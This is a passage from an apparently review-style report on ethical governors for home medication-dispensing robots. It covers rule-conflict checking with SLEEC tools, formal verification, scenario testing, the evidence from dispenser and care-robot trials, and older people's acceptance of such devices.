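An outdated prescription can cause the governor to err even when the sensors work. In a Swedish system that Gargioni and colleagues describe, a doctor enters the prescription in one system and a nurse or home carer enters the medication details in the dispenser's software, so the two can differ. A direct link to the prescription record would help, and the schedule should carry a review date. When that date passes, the robot should ask the pharmacist to confirm the schedule, but keep following it in the meantime unless there is reason to think a medicine has changed. If the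 resident says her doctor has stopped a tablet, the robot should ask the pharmacist that day.

Fourteen of the reviewed designs use Wi-Fi and six use a cloud server, but Gargioni and colleagues found no discussion of the risks of depending on them. A safe dispenser needs a battery and its own copy of the schedule so it can release doses and sound reminders without a connection. Since a disconnected robot can't report the failure, a remote service should monitor a regular signal from it and alert someone when the signal stops. The alert should describe the device as offline without implying that the resident missed a dose, but somebody should phone her if she takes insulin.

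After a power cut, the dispenser should check its clock before releasing anything, because a reset clock could make it release the morning dose twice. The governor should log any doses due during the cut as uncertain, and the dispenser should never release them together to catch up.

The readings are the same whether a resident is away or ignoring every reminder. If she has told the robot she is staying with her daughter, it should pause the home reminders and missed-dose alerts until she returns. One prototype in the review copies the schedule to a wearable device that can remind her while she is away, but the dispenser at home still can't detect whether she took anything.

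If the user is unexpectedly absent, the robot should look for her, since she may have fallen, then phone her and the contact she chose. It should tell the contact that it can't find her, because reporting only a missed tablet could make the problem seem less urgent. If she is in hospital, the robot should suspend her old medication schedule until a nurse or pharmacist confirms what she should take when she comes home.

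## Checking a rule set for conflicts and gaps before use

Even with accurate sensors, a governor can fail because two of its rules conflict. The three rules written earlier for the blood-pressure tablet have this fault. Suppose the resident acknowledges the reminder at 8:10 and says "Not today" at 8:15, before the robot has asked her anything. Rule 2 then blocks further reminders. At 8:40 the sensors still haven't detected her taking the tablet, so Rule 1 requires the robot to ask her about it. If that question counts as a reminder, the robot can't obey both rules, and if it doesn't, the robot asks her something she has already answered. Adding "unless she has refused today's dose" to Rule 1 fixes this.

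A careful reader can find such a conflict among three rules, but a set of 30 rules contains 435 pairs, and some conflicts involve more than two rules. Researchers have therefore built software to search for conflicts.

### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

Much of this software works on SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) show in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* how to derive such rules for a robot that helps people dress. Users, lawyers, ethicists and engineers start with a principle such as autonomy and choose a "proxy" for it, something concrete the robot can act on, such as the user's instructions. They then match the proxy to the robot's abilities. This robot can recognise speech and open curtains, so the first rule is that it opens the curtains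 when the user tells it to.

Townsend and colleagues next look for ways the rule could do harm. Opening the curtains while the user is undressed would invade his privacy, so they add an exception that has the robot keep them closed and tell him why. The refusal could upset him badly, so they add another exception that has the robot open them if he is highly distressed. They accept that nobody can be sure of having found every exception.

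Sinem Getir Yaman, Radu Calinescu and colleagues designed a language for writing these rules so that software can check them. A typical rule has the form "when this event happens, then do this within this time, unless this condition holds, then do that instead".

A rule with several exceptions also needs an order for them. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that treating "unless" as a simple "or" leads to logical inconsistencies, and uses an ordered structure instead. The order can also leave a gap. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises. It normally shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages her, or asks how she is if it has already encouraged her. If she has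 a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse, but it does this only after it has encouraged her. A patient who hurts herself but completes every repetition would therefore see the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary control software, so somebody has to check that the software handles them.

### SLEEC rules for a refused medicine

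Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, wrote SLEEC rules for an invented care robot whose user refuses medicine:

| Medicine refused | What the coded rule requires | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Critical to health, such as insulin | Give the medicine and call support within 1 minute | If the urgency is low, do both within 2 hours |
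| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Count the refusal | At 10 refusals, call support and reset the count |

The coded rules differ from the written rules they came from in two ways. The written rules make the robot wait two hours if the urgency is moderate or low. The coded exception covers only low urgency, and its "within 2 hours" allows the robot to act immediately. Software that compares the coded rules with one another can't detect these mistakes, because the coded rules don't contradict each other, so somebody has to compare them with the original wording.

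The rules also require the robot to give critical medicine to a person who has refused it. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that this is the right choice, and they had not yet collected the views of clinicians or patients. The rule is consistent, but for an adult with capacity it would override the right to refuse, which earlier sections defended.

The two categories do not suit the blood-pressure tablet either. If someone classes it as critical but not urgent, the robot gives it to the resident within two hours despite her refusal. If they class it as not critical, nobody hears about her refusals until the tenth, even though she agreed to an alert after three days.

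### What the tools look for

Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, list five faults that their tool can detect. The medication examples here are new:

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | One rule requires an alert after a missed dose and another forbids all alerts |
| Situational conflict | Rules clash only in some circumstances | The resident refuses before Rule 1 makes the robot ask |
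| Redundancy | Removing the rule changes nothing | "Alert within an hour" alongside "alert within 10 minutes" |
| Restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot is meant to do | The robot can't call for help because an unconscious resident can't consent |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something they are meant to prevent | The robot brings a second tablet after the resident has taken the first |

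To detect restrictiveness or insufficiency, the tool needs a list of what the robot must be able to do and what must never happen. The resident's request for her tablet at two o'clock exposed a gap in the three rules. The tool could have found that gap beforehand, but only if somebody had listed a double dose as a concern.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses two tools to check the rules for ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One tool, SLEEC-TK, compares rules two at a time and explores the sequences of events they allow. The other, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set into logic and searches for situations that reveal a fault.

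One ALMI rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but forbids calling for several minutes if that person doesn't agree. If someone falls and refuses the call, and the smoke alarm then sounds, the robot must both call and not call. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute, which leaves time to call before the smoke rule's deadline.

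LEGOS-SLEEC found a worse fault in the fall rule. An unconscious person can't agree to a call, so the robot could never call for help. The revised rule bans calling without her agreement only if she is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether she answers.

The revised rule still leaves a gap when a conscious person refuses help. The robot must not call for help during the first minute, but after that no rule requires or forbids a call, so it could leave her on the floor without breaking any rule. Draper and Sorell's focus groups mostly wanted the robot to summon help despite a refusal, so they would probably ask for a further rule.

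Such faults are common in first drafts. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) report 62 faults in 233 rules written for nine systems by eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor. Kolyakov and colleagues report 40 faults in the same number of rules. That is about one fault for every four rules by the first count and one for every six by the second.

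People without technical training also have to understand what the tool finds. When Kolyakov and colleagues removed irrelevant details from its reports, all four people in a small trial resolved faults faster. But each person worked on different cases with the old and new versions, and the new version also helped with typing, so it is unclear how much the clearer reports contributed. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a language model that helps people understand and resolve conflicts. Its suggestions could be wrong, but designers can run the repaired rules through the checker again.

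### Working through one conflict

Suppose a care provider's nursing manager writes, "Alert the care worker within 10 minutes of a missed dose." Its privacy officer writes, "Do not share health information without consent." The two rules name different actions, so a checker would treat them as unrelated until somebody specifies that alerting the care worker shares health information. The ban also needs a starting event and a duration. Here it starts when the resident misses a dose and lasts a day:

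- **Alert rule:** when DoseMissed then AlertCareWorker within 10 minutes
- **Consent rule:** when DoseMissed and (not consentsToAlert) then not AlertCareWorker within 24 hours

If she misses a dose at nine and hasn't consented, one rule requires the robot to alert the care worker by ten past nine and another forbids the alert until nine the next morning. If she has consented, only the alert rule applies, so the conflict is situational. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which a user at high risk asks for privacy and doesn't consent to escalation.

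An exception to the alert rule repairs it:

- **Repaired alert rule:** when DoseMissed then AlertCareWorker within 10 minutes unless (not consentsToAlert) then LogMissedDose within 10 minutes

| Has she consented at nine? | Repaired alert rule | Consent rule | How the robot obeys both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Alert by 9:10 | Doesn't apply | It alerts the care worker |
| No | Log the dose by 9:10 | No alert for 24 hours | It logs the dose |

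The two rules now work together if she misses one dose, but they can still conflict if she misses two. Suppose she hasn't consented at nine, consents at noon, and misses another dose at six. The alert rule requires an alert by ten past six, but the ban that began that morning stays in force for several more hours. A table with one row for each answer doesn't show this conflict, because it depends on what happened earlier in the day. The tools are better than people at searching through sequences of events.

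The governor can avoid the second conflict by checking her consent when it decides whether to send an alert, and applying the ban to that decision alone. It sends the alert if she consents at that moment and otherwise logs the dose. The morning's ban no longer affects the evening, and if she withdraws her consent at five past nine, the robot will not send any alert that is still pending. This works only if no other component can send an alert.

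The rules could still fail a resident who is unconscious after missing her insulin. If consentsToAlert means she said yes that day, the robot would treat her silence as a refusal, which is the fault LEGOS-SLEEC found in ALMI. The measure should instead refer to her advance agreement and any later changes to it.

### Proving what a governor will do

Even if the rules have no conflicts or gaps, the robot's program may not follow them. Formal verification can show that the program satisfies a stated property. One common method is model checking, in which software explores every state that a program or model can reach and looks for one that breaks the property. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) calls precise, consistent and complete requirements a necessary first step, and warns that what is obviously reasonable to people is very difficult to write down for a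 machine.

Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, an agent that chooses between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. Each plan comes with a list of the ethical principles it would violate, such as not colliding with people, and ETHAN ranks the plans by a fixed policy. Dennis and colleagues proved that ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse under that policy.

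In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to an earlier version of the Bristol robot that simulates the results of its actions. They rebuilt its decision-making as an agent and replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome is and whether a human or the robot suffers it. This made the program easier to check, but the proof covers only the rebuilt version, not the scoring formula in Vanderelst and Winfield's later robot.

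The model checker AJPF can check the same program code that the agent will run. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), this happens before the agent goes into operation, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The properties AJPF checks can refer to the agent's beliefs, meaning what its program currently holds as true.

For the blood-pressure tablet, one property to check might be that the governor alerts the nurse whenever it has recorded the resident's dose as missed or uncertain on each of the last three days. Each day's dose can be recorded as taken, missed or uncertain, so there are 27 possible sequences for three days, and eight of them contain no taken dose. A model checker would cover all 27, so it would find a programming error that reset the count of missed or uncertain days after an uncertain day, even if that happened only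 when the uncertain day came second.

The proof doesn't show that the belief is true. If the resident took all three tablets from a spare box, the governor would believe she had missed them and alert the nurse, as the property requires. The proof also doesn't show that the rule is good. A designer could write a rule requiring the robot to report every skipped painkiller to her son, and then prove that the robot always does. Dennis and Fisher make a similar distinction between errors in programming the rules and rules that don't reflect people's values.

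They also argue that building an ethical machine would be hard even if philosophers agreed about morality. The machine has to balance several values, often quickly, using very different kinds of evidence. It may also need to propose actions of its own, explain its choices and let engineers verify them. These demands can conflict. For instance, standard methods for optimising several goals at once tend to make decisions harder to explain and verify.

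Dennis and Fisher suggest having separate components assess the evidence about each value, such as safety or privacy, and an "ethical arbiter" make the decision. Engineers could then prove properties of the arbiter and test the accuracy of the evidence separately. They don't claim that this division solves the difficulties, but it would make clear which part of the robot a proof covers.

Bremner later wrote with Dennis, Fisher and Winfield about proactive, transparent and verifiable ethical reasoning for robots. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024) lists three verified examples, which concern a smart home, a person approaching a hazard and an unmanned aircraft, but none concerns a medication robot.

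*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) still called it an open question how to specify the properties to prove. SLEEC rules offer one answer, because engineers can check a robot's design against them. Calinescu and colleagues describe an ALMI design that let the robot carry on with its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produced a sequence in which someone fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help after five minutes instead of the permitted four.

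### Simulation and scenario tests

Simulation can test the governor together with the surrounding software. De Sanctis and colleagues tested their exercise robot's nine rules on 750 sets of randomly chosen conditions, and the governor selected the expected action every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104, which is fast enough for a reminder.

The expected actions came from the rules themselves, so the result shows that the software applied them correctly. Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed the rules and improved several, but no patients or nurses took part. The researchers supplied the conditions directly to the software, so the test didn't cover mistakes in sensing.

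Random tests can miss rare combinations. If a fault appears only when ten yes-or-no conditions each have a particular value, each random test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of revealing it, and 750 tests would miss it about 48% of the time. A model checker that covered those conditions would find it.

Scenario tests start from a story and a response that people have agreed on beforehand. At least some of those people should not have written the rules, or the tests may repeat the same assumptions. For the resident, useful scenarios would include false or missing information:

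| What happens | What the robot's software receives | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| She takes a tablet from a spare box | The dispenser is still full | Ask her once, without claiming that she missed the dose |
| Her doctor stops the tablet | The old schedule, and her word that it has changed | Stop prompting for it and ask the pharmacist that day |
| She withdraws consent after missing a dose | Her new instruction, before the alert goes out | Log the dose without sending the alert |
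| She refuses insulin and the nurse doesn't answer | A refusal, then an unanswered call | Call the second contact |

Such tests can also show whether people approve of what the robot does. Ethicists rated Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation for this purpose, and the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test had the same aim. A simulated resident only does what a programmer thought of, so the last tests should use the actual device, with volunteers who mumble, change their minds and put tablets down in unexpected places.

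### An acceptance checklist

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into logic for standard solvers, adds that an ethical review of the entire system remains essential. Before accepting a medication robot with a governor, a buyer or reviewer could ask the supplier for:

1. every rule in plain language, with its exceptions and time limits, and the name of somebody who has compared this version with the code;
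2. the results of a conflict check on the whole rule set, including who decided how to resolve each conflict;
3. a list of what the robot must always be able to do and what it must never do, and evidence that the rules satisfy both;
4. for any claim of formal verification, the exact property, the software version, and what the proof assumes about the sensors;
5. the results of scenario tests on the actual device, including wrong sensor readings, a lost connection and withdrawn consent;
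6. a demonstration of what the robot does when no rule applies;
7. a commitment to repeat the checks whenever someone changes the rules, the software or the resident's agreement.

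## Evidence that reminders and dispensers work reliably

A medication robot could pass all of those checks and still not help anyone take their medicine. Researchers have studied whether reminders and dispensers help people at home, mostly using devices that follow a set schedule and a simple alert rule. None of the studies tested an ethical governor, so their results are evidence only about reminding and dispensing.

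### The spencer pilot

Spencer is a dispenser with a touch screen. It releases pouches that each hold all the medicines for one time of day and reports to a pharmacist whether somebody collected each pouch. Patel, Ivo and colleagues (2022), in *An In-Home Medication Dispensing System to Support Medication Adherence*, followed 58 people in Ontario, aged 48 to 90, who were to use the dispenser for six months. Each took at least one long-term medicine.

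Average adherence was 98%. A dose counted as taken if the pouch left the dispenser within two hours of the scheduled time, so the figure doesn't measure whether people swallowed the tablets. It could also understate adherence, because a pouch collected three hours late counted as missed even if the person then took all the tablets.

Nine people withdrew and one died, but Patel and colleagues kept the data collected before then. The device lost data when someone disconnected it from the internet or removed its batteries, and sometimes for unidentified reasons. The researchers filled gaps of up to six readings by carrying the last recorded value forward. If a participant collected every pouch on Monday and the dispenser then recorded nothing until the following Monday, the six days in between would count as perfect adherence. The researchers excluded anyone with a longer gap from that month's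 average. They acknowledge that this method may have overstated adherence.

The pilot had no control group and didn't measure how well people took their medicine beforehand. The 98% also can't be fairly compared with the World Health Organization's estimate that people in high-income countries take about half of their long-term medicines as prescribed, because the researchers didn't look for people who missed doses. They approached, among others, adults who had already shown an interest in the dispenser, and 40 of the 58 participants were already using some kind of medication aid, so many of them might have scored well without spencer.

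A high adherence score does not show that a patient's medicines are safe. The pharmacists identified 117 problems with the medicines of 39 participants, and only three of these were failures to take a medicine as directed. Another 23 were dangerously high doses and 19 were adverse reactions. Some of the problems involved over-the-counter medicines, which may not have been in the dispenser. Still, a device can deliver a harmful dose on time, and better adherence would then make the patient worse.

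### A home robot for chronic lung disease

Broadbent, Garrett and colleagues (2018), in *Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, ran a stronger test with 60 patients who were leaving an Auckland hospital after treatment for this disease, which obstructs the airways. They randomly assigned half the patients to usual care plus a small robot called iRobi for four months, and the other half to usual care alone. The robot reminded patients to take their medicines and do their exercises, and took weekly health measurements.

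Patients in both groups had inhalers that recorded each use electronically. The robot group took 48.5% of their prescribed long-acting inhaler puffs and the control group took 29.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This is better evidence than the spencer figure because the same kind of device measured both groups. However, an inhaler's record shows that it released a puff, not that the medicine reached the patient's lungs.

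The result is also less certain than it looks. The inhaler data covered 26 people in the control group and only 19 in the robot group, so the two groups may have been less alike than randomisation would have made them. When Broadbent and colleagues adjusted for other illnesses and earlier hospital stays, the gap was still about 20 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 43.

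Patients in the robot group also had human help. If a patient missed a medicine more than three times in a row, the system alerted a physiotherapist, who phoned to discuss it. The physiotherapists worked from nine to five on weekdays, so a run of missed doses that began on a Friday evening might not lead to a call until Monday. Over the trial, they spent 49 hours on medical issues they had spotted through monitoring, all of them in the robot group. The trial therefore tested the robot and the physiotherapists' support together, and can't show how much the reminders achieved alone.

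Half of the robots delivered had technical problems, including lost connections, unresponsive touch screens and failed hard disks. The physiotherapists spent another 62 hours on troubleshooting. One patient complained that the robot "would tell me to take medications I had already taken", a mistake that could lead to a double dose. Broadbent and colleagues reported no harm from the robots, and later changed the software so that the robot could keep working during a brief loss of connection. A governor installed on the 2018 robots would also have stopped working whenever the hardware failed.

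### Dispensing robots in Nordic home care

The Evondos E300 is a Finnish robot that releases sachets of medicine to people who receive home care. Rantanen and colleagues gave it to 27 people living at home, who retrieved their sachets on time after 98.7% of alerts, according to *Improved Medication Adherence of an Elderly Diabetic Patient at a Dwelling Home* (Suzuki, Takahashi and Tofukuji, 2024). As with spencer, this measures whether patients collected their medicine, not whether they swallowed it. They used the robot for 727 days in total, or about 27 days each, which is too short to show whether people start to ignore it once the novelty wears off.

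Suzuki and colleagues also cite research by Turjamaa and colleagues on medication robots in Finnish home care. If the patient doesn't respond to repeated reminders, the robot keeps the dose locked inside and notifies the home-care staff. This makes it harder to take a late dose by mistake and gives staff a reason to check on the patient. But staff get the same report whether the patient has decided to skip a painkiller or forgotten a heart medicine, unless somebody has set the robot up differently.

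These robots depend on staff who fill them, respond to their messages and know how to use them. Turjamaa and colleagues found that home-care workers needed a proper introduction to the robot before it arrived. A family that bought the same robot but had nobody to answer its alerts could not expect the same result.

### Whether better adherence improved health

People take medicine to stay well, so a trial should also measure their health. The main outcome in Broadbent and colleagues' trial was time in hospital for breathing problems. Each group had 15 such admissions. The robot group spent 50 days in hospital and the control group 65, but the difference was far from statistically significant, and one very long stay can produce a gap of that size. The published totals also show more hospital days for the patients who completed the trial than for all patients together, which is impossible if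 both are simple sums.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Broadbent and colleagues note that larger trials of remote care for the same disease hadn't reduced admissions either. Their own participants were also very ill. Half had the most severe grade of airway obstruction, and even the robot group missed about half of their long-acting doses.

A small Japanese study is closer to the running example. Suzuki and colleagues report that four people with high blood pressure used an early version of their dispenser for three months. According to the dispenser's record, all four took every dose, but their blood pressure did not change significantly. A study of four people can detect only a large change. Still, the result shows that a dispenser can record perfect adherence without any visible benefit.

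Suzuki and colleagues' 2024 study had one participant, a 71-year-old woman with diabetes who used a later model called Fookkun for about six months. Her daughters and the pharmacist reported that she stopped forgetting her medicine. Her HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over recent months, stayed the same. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the device might need more time to have an effect. A simpler explanation is that she had little to gain, because before the study she forgot only one or two evening doses at weekends.

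Fookkun did help in a way that had little to do with adherence. One August evening its user missed a dose, and the device phoned her two daughters and her pharmacist in turn, but none of them could answer immediately. Her elder daughter then rang her, got no reply and eventually learned from neighbours that she had fallen ill in a supermarket and gone to hospital by ambulance. Her family learned from the alert that something was wrong, though she was already in hospital by then.

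The dispenser's record would have misled a governor. It used a cross to mark a missed dose, and it showed one for every dose during her hospital stay, although the dispenser had no data on what the hospital had given her. It also showed a cross every day at noon, when she had no medicine to take. Her pharmacist could allow for these crosses, but software that simply counted them would have recorded a missed dose every day for six months.

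### The UC Davis trials for people with memory loss

UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) announced research into whether a home device can help people with cognitive impairment keep to their medication. Two trials at the Californian university fit that description, both of devices from HiDO Technologies. UC Davis' *Improve Medication Safety for People Living with Dementia* gives the details of the first, and UC Davis' *Treatment Adherence clinical trials* lists both:

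| | HiDO-ALZ trial | HomeCare trial |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 50 people | 120 people |
| Who takes part | People aged 65 or over with a dementia diagnosis | People aged 65 or over with dementia |
| Comparison | A control group, and each person's own adherence beforehand | Usual methods, such as pill bottles or blister packs |
| What the researchers plan to measure | Adherence, health outcomes and how well the system works | Mainly adherence, and also hospital and emergency visits, cognition, caregiver burden and quality of life |
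| Status | Open to participants | Not yet open |

Neither trial has results. Both are randomized, and the second follows people for 12 months, longer than any study described so far.

The HiDO-ALZ device recognises the person's face before it dispenses, then films them taking the dose. The video should provide better evidence of swallowing than a pouch count, although cameras have limits. Before the trial begins, a pharmacist reviews each participant's medicines and asks the prescriber to remove or justify any contraindicated ones. This reduces the risk that the device will improve adherence to an unsafe prescription.

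The entry rules limit what the trial can show about refusal. Each participant needs a study partner, such as a spouse or adult child, who agrees to receive an alert when the participant misses a dose. Someone who wants to hide missed doses from their family is unlikely to join. The trial also excludes people who score below 15 on a 30-point test of memory and thinking, because they may not be able to use the device alone.

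In the HomeCare trial, how the researchers measure adherence may cause more trouble. According to an abstract in OpenGrants, a database of research funding, for what appears to be the same trial, they plan to use the device's automatic logs for one group and the participants' own records for the other. Those methods can give very different results. At the end of Broadbent and colleagues' trial, the two groups had similar average scores on an adherence questionnaire, 22.3 and 23.1, although the inhalers had recorded a gap of 19 percentage points. Part of any difference between the HomeCare group and the other could therefore come from the method. People with dementia may also find it hard to remember what they took. Counting the remaining tablets in both groups would be fairer.

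According to the same abstract, an earlier pilot of HomeCare reduced hospital admissions by 80%. That would be extraordinary, since the New Zealand robot didn't reduce admissions compared with usual care. The new trial could test this. If 18 of the 60 people in the usual-care group went into hospital during the year, an 80% reduction would mean about four in the HomeCare group, a difference that would be easy to detect. A 20% reduction would mean about 14, which a trial of this size couldn't distinguish from chance.

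### Who takes part and who runs the studies

Volunteers for these studies are often people who need the device least. In the New Zealand trial, patients who disliked the robot tended to have better adherence from the start, and several said they already managed their medicine well. Broadbent and colleagues recommend offering robots only to people who struggle to manage their medicine. Reminders can help when there is room to improve. In a study of reminders for glaucoma medicine that Suzuki and colleagues cite, adherence rose from 54% to 73% among the 20 people who got reminders and did not change significantly among 19 who didn't.

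One of HiDO's earlier trials took a similar approach. According to Veeva's *Preventing medication mismanagement in people living with dementia*, it planned to enrol 70 people with both dementia and diabetes whose records showed difficulty controlling a measure such as blood sugar or blood pressure. A better score among these people would be stronger evidence than another high score among careful volunteers.

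Most of the studies lasted six months or less. An older one, in which 96 frail people in home care used a dispenser called MD.2, lasted a year. Patel, Laeer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Usability of an automated medication dispensation device and adherence dashboard* that nurses refilled it every two weeks and that participants had frequent contact with health workers. The study measured how useful and reliable people found the dispenser, so it is weak evidence about how many doses they took.

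People with dementia are missing from much of this research. The spencer pilot excluded those with severe cognitive impairment and anyone who couldn't show a pharmacist that they could work the device. The Fookkun study excluded anyone with dementia, and so does the new study that Patel and Laeer's team planned. These exclusions have practical reasons, since participants have to learn the device and consent to the research. But we can learn little from the results about many of the people whose families would want a dispenser. In one test that Patel, Laeer and colleagues describe, people with normal scores on a memory and thinking test completed 69% of the tasks on a dispenser, compared with 34% for those with lower scores.

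Manufacturers are also closely involved. The spencer paper lists Catalyst Healthcare, which makes the dispenser, among its author affiliations, and HiDO sponsors the trial of its own device. This makes independent measurement and a published plan more important, though it doesn't make the results false, and small companies may struggle to find other funding.

Company announcements deserve particular caution. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) says that medication reminders led to better health in a pilot programme, citing participants' own reports. People who liked the robot may sincerely believe this, but without medical records or a comparison group, nobody can tell whether their health improved or whether the reminders were the cause.

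### How to test a governor

A trial that gave one group a robot with a governor and the other group usual care would provide almost no evidence about the governor, because the reminders alone might explain any better results in the first group. Both groups need the same robot, sensors, reminders and staff, and only the software that decides what to do after a missed dose should differ.

The fixed alert rule in Broadbent and colleagues' robot would be a good comparison for a governor. The governor ought to improve on it, for example by treating insulin differently from a painkiller or by stopping reminders when someone has clearly refused. A third group should have a simple counter that follows the steps each resident has agreed to. If the governor does no better than the counter, a care home has little reason to install the more complicated system.

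Adherence would be a poor main outcome. A robot that nagged the resident every five minutes and told her whole family about each missed tablet might achieve the highest adherence of all. The trial would need to count mistakes in both directions:

- alerts that went to someone the resident had not agreed to, or about a dose she had taken;
- reminders that continued after a clear refusal;
- dangerous missed doses that nobody followed up, and how long the others waited for a human response.

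A study of an ethical governor should also record hospital admissions and staff time, since a governor that protects residents by constantly sending nurses to visit may be unaffordable. The people judging whether each decision was acceptable shouldn't know which software made it, and some of them should be older people who use such devices. The researchers would also need evidence from a source other than the robot of what the resident took. Otherwise they would blame the governor for a faulty sensor, or overlook a bad decision because the sensor's readings didn't show it.

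A trial comparing the governor with the fixed rule should recruit people who miss doses. Fifty people prescribed one tablet a day for six months would be due about 9,100 doses. At the spencer pilot's adherence rate of 98%, they would miss about 180. If the governor and the fixed rule disagreed about one missed dose in ten, the trial would have only 18 disagreements to examine. At the adherence rate in Broadbent and colleagues' robot group, they would miss nearly 4,700 doses, and the trial would have several hundred disagreements. The trial should include people with mild cognitive impairment, because their refusals are the hardest to interpret.

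An easier first step would be to run the governor silently. The fixed rule would control the robot while the governor recorded what it would have done, and reviewers would examine the cases where the two differed. No resident would be at risk from an untested decision. But a silent governor never asks the resident anything, so this test can't show whether she would have explained that the tablet makes her dizzy or refused to answer.

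No published trial appears to have compared a care robot with and without an ethical governor in people's homes. Tests of the governors described earlier have used ethicists' questionnaires, acted videos and simulated residents.

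## Evidence on acceptance by older people and carers

Researchers often report that older people "accept" robots, but the word can mean several things. A resident may enjoy seeing a robot deliver a tablet but not want the robot at home. She may agree to have it, then unplug it within months. Or she may use it happily for years and be furious when she learns that it reported three skipped tablets to her nurse. A governor controls when the robot sends such reports, but there is far less evidence on whether people accept them than on whether people like robots.

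### Watching a robot deliver medicine

In *Older users' acceptance of an assistive robot*, Beer, Prakash and colleagues (2017) showed a human-sized robot with two arms to 12 people aged 68 to 79. In a home-like laboratory, the robot searched the living room for the participant, rolled up to them and held out a medicine bottle until they took it. It also tidied a table and learned to turn off a light. Afterwards, participants gave robots better ratings on eight of 12 questions about usefulness and ease of use.

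The researchers hadn't told participants beforehand that the study involved robots, so it didn't especially attract enthusiasts. But the robot's task ended when the person grasped the bottle, so the study didn't test what it would do if they put the bottle down unopened. The better ratings therefore concern its skill at fetching things.

People can also like a robot without wanting its help. WORLD's *A robot for grandma* describes a yearlong project at a senior community in Ohio, where one resident spent more than an hour talking to a robot called Navi about religion and politics. Many residents enjoyed chatting with it but said they didn't need a robot yet.

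### The Sava pilot

Sava is a Pepper robot that its developers trained for conversation and emotional support. In a pilot that the research team describes in Bioethics Today, 11 older adults and nine family care partners interacted with it. They cared most about whether the robot suited the person and was good company. Nearly all of those interviewed thought such a robot could help with loneliness, and one called it an "emotional support robot". Many also worried that it would talk down to older people or treat them like children.

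The team had not yet published the full results when it wrote the essay. The essay doesn't mention Sava giving medicine reminders or sending alerts during the pilot, so the participants' views are evidence about a robot's company and manners. The worry about patronising language does apply to reminders, though, because the robot could word a reminder insultingly even if a governor timed it well.

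The team proposes "ethical guidance functions" for how a robot like Sava should make decisions. These could use the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which bases a judgement on a person's character, the quality of the action and its likely consequences. The robot would predict the consequences by simulating the home, then express its verdict in deontic logic, which Arkin and his colleagues had also suggested for healthcare. In one of the team's examples, a person who wants to enter the home might be an intruder or a neighbour who heard the resident fall.

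Another example is deciding when to dispense medicine that a patient hasn't asked for. The essay doesn't explain how much each part of the model should count, so somebody still has to set the weights, as with prima facie duties.

The team also wants the robot's language model to run offline in the home, which would protect the resident's data. The robot would still need a connection for alerts, but designers could give only the governor access to it.

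### Agreeing to have a device

Older people don't always take up companion robots quickly, even when they are free. The Olympic Area Agency on Aging in Washington State chose 20 rural older people to receive ElliQ free for a year, according to OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023). The organiser had hoped to enrol half of the participants within about a month of the launch, but The Daily World's *AI companions still available* later reported that some robots were left. People may have been reluctant, or they may not have heard of the offer.

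New York State announced more than 800 free ElliQ robots in May 2022 and had not handed them all out by September 2023. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors, but ElliQ isn’t one-size-fits-all* (2023) reports that staff in one county screen applicants and don't offer the robot to people with dementia. Any caregivers also say whether they think the person is a good match. Excluding people with dementia may be sensible for a companion robot, but it leaves the same gap in the evidence as the dispenser studies that excluded them.

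Someone other than the older person may also arrange for the robot. Martha Lipham, a resident of a senior living facility in New York State, got her ElliQ because a volunteer who visits her enrolled her in the programme. She came to love it, and once skipped bingo to stay in and talk to it. Another person might keep a robot mainly to please whoever arranged it, and enrolment figures would not show the difference.

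### What users of home dispensers said

*User Perception of Automated Dose Dispensed Medicine in Home Care* (Mertz, Tornbjerg and Nøhr, 2021) reviewed 11 publications to find out how people felt about getting medicine from a machine instead of a member of staff. Most patients were satisfied. Some said they had better control of their medicines because the dispenser gave them a structure and released each dose at a fixed time. The machine supported their independence by taking over a task they found difficult.

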